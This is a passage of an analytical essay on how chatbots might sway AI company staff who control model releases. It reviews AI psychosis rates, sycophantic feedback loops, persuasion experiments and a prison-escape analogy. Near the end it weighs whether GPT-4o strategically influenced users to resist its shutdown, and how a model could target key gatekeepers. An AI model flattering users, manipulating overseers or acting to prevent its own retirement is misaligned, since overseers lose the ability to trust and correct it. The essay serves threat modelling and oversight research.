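Given this objection, a case on the staff would not prove that a model had caused it. The objection is less reassuring about employees who control releases, because a chatbot can influence what a person's illness is about without having caused it. An employee who becomes convinced that the model is a conscious being in captivity might pose a special risk to a release decision, while one who becomes convinced that the neighbours are spying on them probably would not. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common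 theme among the delusions that Morrin and colleagues recorded, appearing in 47 of the 102 reports, although the form for relatives and friends probably raised the number by asking about it directly.

### What the available estimates count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the estimate that covers the most people. It estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

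OpenAI warns that detecting something this rare means accepting false alarms. If the company's system wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 healthy users, it would produce the whole 0.07% even if nobody was ill. The system can also miss people, since someone with severe delusions may use ChatGPT only for help with spreadsheets. Outsiders can't tell which error is larger. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody outside the company has validated the figures. According to the investigation that the Pulitzer Center republished, the members of OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing don't know how the company arrived at them either.

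The 0.07% is not comparable with the rates of first psychosis, although it falls between Simon's two figures of 0.046% and 0.086%. Simon's team counted people who became ill for the first time during a year, while OpenAI counted everyone who showed signs during a week, including people who had been ill for a decade. The weekly share also can't be converted into a yearly one, which would be 0.07% if the same users showed signs every week but more than 3% if they were different people each week.

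In *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2025, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander estimated the rate another way, by surveying his readers. He didn't tell them the subject beforehand, then asked whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. "Close" meant themselves, their family, their co-workers and their hundred closest friends, which he guessed would come to 150 people each. His 4,156 respondents would have been reporting on about 623,000 people. They knew of 77 cases, or about 1 in 8,000, which he rounded to 1 in 10,000 a year.

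To test the method, Alexander also asked how many of these people were called Michael or had an identical twin, and the answers came close to the known rates. But a colleague's name is much easier to know than whether he has spent the past month convinced his chatbot is alive. If respondents would have noticed such a belief in only 50 people each, the same 77 cases would imply a rate of about 1 in 2,700.

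Alexander had enough detail on 60 of the cases to classify them as at least loosely psychotic. In 19 of these, the person already had a psychotic illness, and another 19 involved some other risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. Only six people had become fully psychotic with no known warning signs, which is why his strict estimate is ten times lower, at 1 in 100,000. The remaining 16 had picked up strange ideas but otherwise lived mostly normal lives. This last group may be the most important for an AI company, even though a psychiatrist might reasonably leave it out, because people who still function normally still go to work.

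For the Aarhus study, published in 2026, researchers searched the medical notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for "ChatGPT", "chatbot" and common misspellings. The notes covered September 2022 to June 2025. The researchers found mentions for 126 patients and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them, most often by reinforcing delusions.

Thirty-eight out of 54,000 is also 0.07%, but the match isn't meaningful, because these people were already receiving psychiatric care and nobody had systematically asked them about chatbots. Dividing by the 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot gives 30%. Neither figure is a rate of harm among users, because nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used a chatbot. This missing information also weakens both hopeful and gloomy readings of the study's other results. BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* takes the 32 patients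 with apparently constructive uses as evidence that chatbots seldom relieve loneliness, but patients comforted by a chatbot would often have had no reason to tell a nurse.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, thinks the 38 patients are only a small part of the total. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he also attributes part of the rise in such notes to staff becoming more aware of the technology. The researchers stress there that they have not shown a direct causal link, and nobody can say what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot.

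More recent work still doesn't show what share of people chatbots affect. Anthropic and the University of Toronto examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment", which roughly means that the model distorts what users believe or value, or how they act. BGR reports that they found severe examples in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Disempowerment is closer to persuasion than psychotic symptoms are, but this rate is per conversation, and one person can have thousands of conversations. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* describes an early 2026 survey with 97 responses, in which a third of mental health professionals reported having encountered AI psychosis. That is a share of clinicians, each of whom may see hundreds of patients. A literature review, *The Parallel Consultation*, concludes that the evidence so far cannot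 establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

### The arithmetic for a company of 5,000

Even rough rates can show how much the size of a group matters. Suppose that each of N employees has the same chance r of being a case, and that one employee's condition has no bearing on another's. The chance that a given employee is not a case is 1 − r, so the chance that none of them is a case is (1 − r) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one case is whatever remains:

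P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − r)^N

The table applies the known rates to a company with 5,000 staff, slightly smaller than Anthropic in September 2026, and to a hypothetical group of 50 people whose approval matters most.

| Rate | What it counts | Expected cases in 5,000 | Chance of at least one in 5,000 | Chance of at least one in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (OpenAI) | Possible psychosis or mania, in a week | 3.5 | 97% | 3.4% |
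| 0.15% (OpenAI) | Possible heightened attachment, in a week | 7.5 | 99.9% | 7.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 (Astral Codex Ten) | AI psychosis, loosely defined, in a year | 0.5 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 (Astral Codex Ten) | AI psychosis, strictly defined, in a year | 0.05 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 46 in 100,000 (Simon and colleagues) | First psychosis from any cause at ages 30–59, in a year | 2.3 | 90% | 2.3% |

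These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the rows cover different periods and conditions and all use rates from people who don't work at AI companies. Still, at three of the five rates, a company of 5,000 would very probably have at least one person affected. A group of 50 would probably have none at any of the five rates.

Which column matters more depends on how many employees can do serious damage alone. If only the people who approve releases can, the right-hand column is more relevant. But engineers also give models access to internal systems every day, so that group may number in the hundreds or thousands. Small chances also add up across companies and years. Five companies with 50 such people each would accumulate 1,000 person-years in four years. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, the chance of at least one case is nearly 10%.

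The weakest assumption is that cases occur independently. Employees of one company mostly talk to the same few models, so a fault in one model could affect many of them at once. Suppose nobody is affected in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a badly trained model raises the rate to 0.7%. The average is still 0.07%, or 3.5 cases a year, but the chance of any case in a given year falls from 97% to about 10%, and the bad year has about 35 cases. A second reviewer would offer less protection against such a correlated failure because the same model might have affected both reviewers.

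Some evidence suggests that harm does cluster in this way. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. That month it also gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over between chats. Morrin and colleagues found that most reports to the Human Line Project that said when the harm started put it between April and September 2025. They note that growing use could also explain this. The Project also began collecting reports in August 2025, when the events of that spring and summer would have been fresh in people's minds.

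### Whether staff differ from the public

The expected rate of psychosis is higher for young men on staff. Jongsma, Gayer-Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, counted first episodes in 17 areas of Europe and Brazil. The rate was 21.4 per 100,000 overall and 61.0 among men aged 18 to 24. It dropped steeply after that age, though, and most people who can approve the release of a model are probably older than 24.

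People with jobs and degrees, by contrast, tend to have a lower rate of psychosis. In *Initiation of Antipsychotics During the First Year After First‐Episode Psychosis*, a study of 8,052 patients aged 16 to 45, only 31% had been employed in the year before their diagnosis and 17% had a university-level education. If we assume for illustration that seven in ten people of that age were employed, the rate among employed people would be a little under half the average. *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders*, a study in the east of England, also found that patients with a first episode were more often unemployed and poorer than the people around them. Some of this difference is misleading, because people in the early stages of an illness can lose a job or a place at university before they are diagnosed. Some of the youngest patients were also too young to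 have a degree. Even so, an AI company may have a lower rate than average, rather than the unusually high one the sceptic expected.

However, these adjustments are to the ordinary rate of psychosis, and they may not apply to any effect of chatbots. For that, the most obvious difference between staff and the general population is their exposure to chatbots. Survey data cited in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* suggest that heavier chatbot use may go with worse mental health, although lonely or unwell people may simply use chatbots more. Jeff Clark, a psychiatrist interviewed in TechRadar's *‘They find themselves obsessed, forgoing sleep and self-care’*, describes developers so absorbed in working with AI agents that they give up sleep to get more done. He calls this enthusiasm, and distinguishes it from false beliefs about a chatbot's personhood and from psychotic illness. He adds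 that it is normal in parts of Silicon Valley, which could make it harder for colleagues to notice when someone is becoming ill.

The rate also depends on the model. The Pulitzer Center article describes a test in which Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, posed as an increasingly delusional user with five chatbots. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro endorsed the delusions, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became more careful as the conversation went on. A rate from 2025 therefore reflects the models available that year. Staff may be safer than it implies if they use newer models that behave better, and less safe if they spend their days with versions that have not yet had their final safety training.

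### A rate of illness is not a rate of persuasion

Even a perfect estimate of how many employees would become ill would leave the main question open, because illness and persuasion can each occur without the other. Someone with a psychotic illness may have no authority over a model, may have delusions about something else, or may be on sick leave. Severe illness is also comparatively easy to notice. Relatives and friends who sent reports to the Human Line Project described social isolation and broken relationships far more often than people reporting on themselves did, so those close to the person had often seen that something was wrong.

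A healthy reviewer who has come to trust a model too much shows no signs of psychiatric illness, so they would not appear in OpenAI's 0.07%, in hospital records or in a survey of worried friends. These counts might also have missed Blake Lemoine, since no report describes him as having a psychiatric illness.

The belief that AI systems are conscious is also far more common than psychosis or mania. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults believed that AI systems are already conscious. If staff resembled the public, 500 to 1,000 people in a company of 5,000 would believe it. OpenAI's rate for psychosis and mania would predict three or four cases in the same company. The poll does not show how many people got the idea from talking to a chatbot. A company would also need to know how many of its staff would decide differently about a model's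 access or release because of this belief, which counts of patients or users cannot show.

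## Whether staff share the conditions behind the cases

Rates from the public apply to staff only if staff talk to models much as the people in the cases did. An engineer may spend more hours with a model than Allan Brooks spent with ChatGPT but talk to it very differently. Comparing the two requires some idea of which features of the long conversations changed people's minds.

### How a long conversation entrenches a belief

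In folie à deux, a rare psychiatric condition, two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot believes anything.

Their example begins with a worker whose team did not invite them to lunch. The worker suspects this was deliberate and asks a chatbot. The chatbot has no information about the lunch, but its training favoured agreeable answers because the people who rated its answers liked having their views confirmed. So it treats the suspicion as reasonable and perhaps suggests a motive. To the worker, this reads like a second opinion from a well-informed outsider, although it mostly restates their own suspicion more fluently.

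The worker writes back more certain. A chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation, so the worker's new certainty and the chatbot's earlier agreement both shape the next reply, which is likely to go further. As this continues, other people's views influence the worker less. The worker has spent the evening with the chatbot instead of with friends who might have laughed at the idea. A colleague who offers an innocent explanation the next day is contradicting pages of detailed argument, and the worker may also suspect that colleague.

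Dohnány's team simulated this with two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, one playing the worker and the other the chatbot. Over 300 short conversations, a more paranoid message from either side tended to produce a more paranoid reply from the other. But no human took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The simulation shows that the loop can occur in text, but not how strongly a person would respond. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how common the loop is.

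### What 19 users' chat logs contain

Television and radio have long featured in people's delusions without necessarily causing them, and chatbots might be no different. Researchers needed real conversations to find out more. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues obtained logs from 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred others. The logs contain 391,562 messages, about 20,600 per person, in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

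There were too many messages to label by hand, so the team had an AI model apply 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient". Its labels matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time in a sample of 560. By this count, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person at some point. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel.

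More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, or more than 80% by another figure in the same paper. These figures include the 36.3% of messages in which the chatbot summarised the user's point back to them, which a good assistant might do anyway. In 37.5% of messages it told users that they or their ideas had great significance, which is harder to excuse.

These figures describe delusional conversations but can't show what made them delusional. Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of unharmed users, whose chatbots may have flattered them just as much. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long, but this might be because long conversations lead to romance rather than the reverse.

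Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied who influenced whom in a second analysis of logs from 19 users, drawn from the same sources. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, they assumed that each delusional message makes later ones more likely and that this influence fades over the following turns, then estimated how strong it was and how fast it faded along four routes.

| Route of influence | Turns until a message's influence halves | Average multiplier on the odds of a delusional message |
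|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| User's earlier messages on their later ones | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The multipliers are converted from the logarithmic averages that Mehta and colleagues report. A new delusional message from a user had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages did more than anything else to sustain a delusion. When the team removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, the model fitted the logs significantly worse. This is evidence against the idea that the chatbots merely echoed people who would have followed the same course alone.

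The result suggests that the length of a continuous exchange matters, not only how flattering each reply is. It doesn't prove this, because one message can precede and predict another without causing it. A week of bad sleep, for example, could make a user's messages stranger and also keep them talking to a chatbot that responds in kind. The labels are also rough, since human raters disagreed with the software on about a third of the user messages it had marked as delusional.

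A fresh conversation might therefore help, as it did for the software engineer on LessWrong whose chatbot character changed when he restarted the conversation. But the users in Moore's study had about 250 conversations each, and half of those conversations were no longer than 14 messages. Some users deliberately carried their beliefs into new conversations. One kept a message describing the chatbot's supposed personality and pasted it in.

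### How staff work compares with the cases

Because companies publish little about how their red-teamers and reviewers spend their days, much of the comparison has to rest on what the jobs involve.

**Privacy.** Many users in the cases talked to a chatbot alone, and nobody else read the conversation until the damage was done. Staff mostly use company systems, which can keep logs. OpenAI's systems also held Brooks's conversation, but that did not help him while it was going on. Someone has to read the log and recognise what is wrong, which is especially hard with red-teamers because strange conversations are part of their job. Moore's team needed many rounds of revision to get their software to distinguish role-play from sincere statements, and it still made mistakes.

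People who start using a chatbot for a task can still be harmed. In the 185 reports of harm that Morrin and colleagues studied, work or education was the reason for use in 16.2%, compared with 20.0% for companionship, the most common reason. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. Lemoine also started with an assignment, which was to test for prejudice.

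Code review offers less opportunity for this kind of drift. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*, describes a psychiatric theory that blames the way chatbots combine copying the user's way of speaking, personalising their replies and avoiding contradiction. A request to fix a function gives a model little personal material to copy, and tests will often expose a false claim that the code works. A red-teamer, however, may have to discuss feelings, consciousness and the model's wishes for days, often in role-play. According to Mehta and colleagues, some of the delusional conversations seem to have started as role-play or fiction.

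Morrin and colleagues found social isolation in 56.8% of reports. They recorded it as an outcome, so it may often have followed the chatbot use. Having colleagues is probably the greatest advantage staff have over Brooks, but the advantage is smaller if those colleagues talk to the same model. Confidentiality also prevents employees from describing an unreleased model to a spouse or an old friend, who might be the first to find the story odd.

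Brooks spent 300 hours with ChatGPT. Anthropic says users of Claude Code average 20 hours a week, and at that rate an engineer would reach 300 hours in 15 weeks. But the engineer probably spends most of that time giving short instructions and waiting, while Brooks spent his discussing one idea. Long exposure is not enough on its own, or companies would have noticed many more cases by now.

**Sleep and workload.** Loss of sleep appears in 15.7% of Morrin's reports, and the true share could be higher because the forms did not ask about it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a published case of a 41-year-old man who developed delusions about AI after using it at work for long periods with very little sleep. He had also been psychotic before and was taking hormones, so his job was at most one cause among several. Staff may sleep least just before a release, when a manager most needs them to be sceptical.

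| Condition | Red-teamer who converses for weeks | Engineer who reviews code |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Logged, but odd conversations look normal | Logged, and colleagues can read the code |
| Subject | Often personal or role-played | Narrow tasks, many with tests |
| Other people | Colleagues, but possibly long spells alone with one model | Colleagues who work on the same code |
| Hours | Many, in continuous conversation | Many, in short exchanges |
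| Sleep and workload | Worst before a release | Heavy for much of the year |

The red-teamer's work therefore resembles the cases far more closely than the engineer's. Over-reliance is the more likely problem for the engineer. The third premise, that staff have longer contact with more capable models, is true of many employees, but it supports a comparison with Brooks or Lemoine for only a few. These categories are not fixed, since an engineer who reviews code with a model all day can also ask it at night whether it minds being switched off.

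### Whether expertise and intelligence protect people

The fourth premise is that neither selection nor training removes the weakness. AI companies select for intelligence and technical knowledge, and there is some evidence that both help. *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability* (Rhodes and Wood, 1992) pooled earlier experiments and found that more intelligent people were harder to influence on average.

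Expertise also reduces over-reliance, but much of it can remain. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in only 20% of cases and the most experienced in 46%. This task is close to what a reviewer does with a model's finished work, though it differs from resisting an argument.

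Knowing how a model works is a narrower kind of expertise, and its effect is less clear. It should make someone less likely to take a claim of sentience at face value, although it didn't protect Lemoine. But Dohnány and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chatbot's influence on people's answers to general-knowledge questions was predicted better by their belief that it was intelligent than by their belief that it was conscious. AI company staff have good reasons to think their models are intelligent. An engineer who finds talk of machine feelings ridiculous may still accept a model's assessment that a change is safe because its last fifty assessments were right.

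### What warnings and training achieve

Staff also know that models flatter people, and might be expected to discount it. Chandra's team examined this by simulating a perfectly rational user who starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, the user states a leaning and the chatbot reports one piece of evidence. An honest piece of evidence has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. A user who trusts the chatbot should therefore multiply the odds on whichever claim the evidence supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the false claim gets 12 more pieces of support than the true one, its odds rise to about 130 to 1 (1.5 to the 12th power), and the user will be more than 99% sure of it.

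In some rounds, the simulated chatbot flattered the user by reporting whatever best supported the user's stated leaning, whether or not it was true. When it did this in every round, half of the trusting users became 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds. Users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them, and tried to work out how often it did, fared much better. But when it flattered them in 10% to 50% of rounds, they still became certain of the false claim more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became easier to detect and the risk began to fall. Restricting the chatbot to true statements didn't solve the problem, because it could still select the truths that best supported the user's leaning, and users who knew about the flattery found this harder to detect than invented claims.

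Chandra and colleagues conclude that warnings help but don't solve the problem, and that people can hardly be expected to do better than an ideal reasoner. That comparison applies only if people are in the same position as the simulated user, who gets all new evidence from the chatbot and can't leave. A reviewer can run the code or ask someone else. However, two real users, Torres and Brooks, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them and still carried on.

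Experiments suggest that knowing a message comes from an AI does little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

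The effects of a conversation can also last. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had more than 2,000 people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with a chatbot that argued against it. Although participants knew they were talking to an AI, their belief fell by about 20% on average after a few exchanges and was still down by as much two months later. Most of them had moved towards the truth, so this was hardly a failure of judgement. None of the participants in either experiment was guarding anything or had been told to resist, so a gatekeeper who expects an attempt at influence might be harder to persuade.

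Training goes further than a label. In the best-studied method, inoculation, people practise on weakened versions of misleading arguments before they meet the real ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) pooled dozens of experiments and found an average benefit of 0.43 standard deviations over no training. If resistance follows a bell curve, the average trained person would resist better than about two-thirds of untrained people, though the two groups would still overlap a lot.

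The benefit of training also fades. Maertens and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, trained people with an online game about the tricks used in fake news. The effect lasted at least three months in people the researchers tested regularly, but had largely gone after two months in those they did not test in between. A course taken on joining a company would probably wear off long before staff made many of the decisions it was meant to protect.

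Workplace training can be weaker still. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent simulated scam emails to more than 19,000 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Employees who received training when they fell for a scam had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than those who received none. Many spent almost no time on the training page, so better training might have achieved more. Many AI company employees would presumably take a warning about their own product more seriously than hospital workers take one about email.

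The fourth premise is therefore true as worded, because nothing in this evidence suggests that selection or training removes the weakness entirely. This is a modest claim, though, because expertise and repeated training may still reduce the weakness a lot. No one has measured how much they reduce it in people who work with AI models every day.

### Trained staff at Clinton Correctional Facility

Prisons offer a closer comparison than phishing, because they train staff to resist manipulation by people who want to get out. In June 2015, Richard Matt and David Sweat, both convicted murderers, escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who supervised inmates in the tailor shop, had smuggled in hacksaw blades and other tools, some of them hidden in frozen meat. Gene Palmer, a correction officer, took the meat to Matt without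 putting it through a metal detector. Police killed Matt and captured Sweat during a three-week manhunt. Mitchell and Palmer served time.

The New York State Inspector General reported in 2016 that staff had received training against manipulation by inmates. Mitchell broke the rules anyway. She had become close to both men over many months, and told investigators that she enjoyed their attention and the thought of a different life. The prison had looked into her relationship with Sweat and moved him out of the tailor shop, but she kept working there with Matt.

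Palmer is arguably the more useful example for an AI company. He had done Matt favours for years and accepted paintings from him, but he said he did not know that the meat contained tools. If so, he skipped a check for people he had come to trust, and nobody persuaded him to help with an escape. The Inspector General found that such lapses were common at Clinton. Officers failed to search employees' bags properly at the gate and didn't do the night counts that should have revealed Sweat's absence while he was cutting a way out. Better training for Mitchell would not have fixed the missed counts.

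The comparison between prisons and AI companies has limits. Unlike the chatbots in the cases, Matt and Sweat had an obvious aim, worked towards it for months, and could offer human company and gifts. A prison employee also never has a good reason to bring an inmate a hacksaw blade, so prison training can consist largely of firm prohibitions. Such a rule could not work for a reviewer, who has to approve a model's work when it is good enough.

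The escape is also famous because it succeeded, and many prison employees take similar training and never smuggle anything. The Clinton case therefore shows that training can fail with people who know exactly what they are guarding against, but not how often it does. In one respect the comparison may understate the risk to an AI company, because Matt could manipulate only the few employees he met, while a single model may talk to nearly everyone in the company.

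### The reply that chatbots meet unmet needs

Mitchell's explanation for her conduct fits a different view of the cases. During the 2025 online discussion of the rumour that a high-ranking person had AI psychosis, one participant objected to the idea that chatbots overpower people's minds. People used to say the same of cults, the participant argued, but cults keep only a few per cent of those they attract, and those who stay have found something they could not get elsewhere. The participant thought a better comparison was someone who, after years of being single, becomes infatuated and moves to another city to be with the person they love. The infatuation overturns their life, but the other person did not brainwash them.

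Some of the evidence supports this. Companionship was the leading reason for chatbot use in Morrin's reports. Dohnány and colleagues cite studies by OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy use to loneliness and emotional dependence, and found the worst outcomes mostly among the most isolated people. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes a user who turned to chatbot characters to escape an isolating job. The user later left the job but could not give up the chatbots, which suggests that a habit can outlast the need that started it.

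Another participant in the discussion replied that influence doesn't require any special need, since whole societies raise most of their members to share one religion. Unmet needs such as loneliness may explain why people keep talking to a chatbot, but of the two accounts, only the feedback loop explains why they come to believe in a false universe or a world-changing formula. Both accounts can be right, since a need can keep a person in the conversation while the feedback changes what they believe.

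The two accounts imply different risks for staff. If feedback matters most, risk should rise with the length and continuity of conversations, and red-teamers should be in the most danger whatever their private lives are like. If needs matter most, a contented red-teamer could talk to a model for months without harm. A lonely engineer who had just moved across the country for the job would be at greater risk, perhaps from conversations at home with a public chatbot, which the company does not log.

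The needs could also be professional. A researcher whose favorite theory interests no one else may welcome a model that praises it, and an employee whose safety warnings go unanswered may come to trust a model that always responds to them as serious concerns. A reviewer with too much work mainly needs time, and can save it by skipping careful checks when a model's reassurance makes them seem unnecessary. On this view, companies could lower the risk by reducing reviewers' workloads and taking employees' concerns seriously, as well as by warning staff about chatbots.

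A company would find it much harder to pick out vulnerable employees in advance. People often discover a need only when something starts to meet it, and staff who thought they might lose access by answering honestly would have good reason to hide a need they knew about. A company could instead ask employees in confidence about their workload, their isolation and the hours they spend talking with the model, and see which best predicts a later change in how much they trust it. Serious cases would probably be too rare to settle the question, but smaller changes in trust might be common enough to measure.

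## Accidental persuasion, deliberate persuasion and more capable models

Loneliness, overwork and feedback loops help explain why people come to trust a chatbot, but they explain little about why the model produced what it did. A reviewer could be equally convinced by a model that flatters everyone by accident and by one that targets that reviewer to achieve some goal, but a company would have to look in different places to find each.

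The difference also affects the third premise, that staff have longer contact with more capable models. If a new model is twice as good at persuading people as the last one but tries a tenth as often, staff may be safer with the new one. A model's ability to persuade and its propensity to try therefore need separate evidence.

### Three explanations of the GPT-4o campaign

Users' successful campaign to bring back GPT-4o shows how hard it can be to tell accidental persuasion from deliberate persuasion. The simplest explanation is that the model's flattery pleased users, who then campaigned for it on their own.

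Abram Demski, the AI safety researcher who had passed on the rumour about a high-ranking person, first described the campaign as the work of the model's "brainwashed minions". When another participant objected, he conceded that the story was probably mostly one of sycophancy. But he maintained that GPT-4o had shown what a model can do to people, and that a later model might do the same on purpose, or a malicious developer might train one to.

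A different participant proposed selection as an explanation. If a company keeps whichever models its users would fight hardest to save, or trains each new model on users' ratings of the last one, then after several rounds the surviving models will be ones that people defend, even though no model or manager planned it. OpenAI's retreat in August 2025 looks like one such round, but OpenAI still retired GPT-4o in 2026, as *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) mentions. Training on ratings is probably the stronger form of selection, because it changes the next model.

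The remaining explanation is strategy, in which a model influences people to serve an aim, such as its own survival or a task that someone set. One participant suggested that some copies of GPT-4o had tried to prevent the shutdown, for example by drafting emails to OpenAI's researchers, while others had not. But users may have requested those emails. Demski also observed that the personas in these conversations often dwell on being shut down, which could as easily come from the science fiction in the training data as from an aim. Better evidence would be logs in which GPT-4o raised the shutdown with users who had no opinion on it and pressed them to act, but nobody in the discussion produced such logs.

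Flattery is enough to explain the campaign. Selection is a reason to care how OpenAI responded to it, and strategy remains a guess.

### What each explanation predicts about staff

If flattery is the main cause, employees who talk to a model at length should become surer of whatever they already thought. A manager who favours release would gain confidence, and a colleague who distrusts the model would get help writing a sharper objection. Some of these errors would cancel out across a group, but not those in views that most of the staff share, such as the view that their company's model is good. A company could look for the effect by asking employees their opinions before and after a long project with the model.

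Selection works more slowly, and it involves staff both as users who may become attached to a model and, in some cases, as the people who decide which version to train further. If two candidate versions perform equally well and staff keep choosing the one they enjoy working with, later models will become more likable to the people who oversee them, even though no single conversation would look wrong. One possible sign would be staff objecting to limits on a popular internal model more strongly than its record justifies. This would be ambiguous, because a model can be popular for good reasons, as some users of GPT-4o insisted it was.

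A strategic model would probably push people in the same direction whatever they thought beforehand, and concentrate on those whose decisions matter to its aim. The average effect across 5,000 employees could then be close to zero even if one gatekeeper had changed their mind completely. A survey that found no general drift in opinion would therefore be reassuring about flattery but would provide almost no evidence about strategic persuasion. To detect that, the company would have to examine the few conversations that came before important decisions.

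### How well models persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, and compared the effect with that of a non-political chat.

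The researchers sought out strong human opponents. One group had come through a tournament of 1,154 online workers. Another was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The third study used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

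| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against a slowed AI | 9.7 | 0.0 |

The coached debaters still lost to the AI after spending eight hours with a tool that let them practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They drew level only when the researchers also limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before sending each one, as the debaters had. Without these limits, it wrote almost 300 words at a time and replied in under a second.

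This suggests that the AI was more persuasive because it supplied more material, not because it had any special psychological insight. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when slowed down. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted most of the variation in persuasiveness. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong.

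This is the study's most worrying result for a reviewer, who reads a model's long account of why a change is safe at full speed and length, as participants did when the AI was more persuasive than humans. But a reviewer can test some of the claims, and usually knows more about the subject than a member of the public knows about British policy. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. This suggests that knowledge may offer some protection, although the comparison is between AI and human persuaders and doesn't directly measure resistance to persuasion.

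In the fourth experiment, participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for years. Those who talked to the canvassers gave nearly 7 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. The AI's advantage therefore extended from opinions to behaviour, though only to behaviour that cost participants at most £1.

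Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. This time, 2,782 people from the first three studies rated their opinions again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The fading matters less when someone is deciding whether to approve a release, because they could approve it on the day of the conversation. Staff also talk to models again the next day, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations keep the effect going.

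### Whether laboratory results overstate influence in the world

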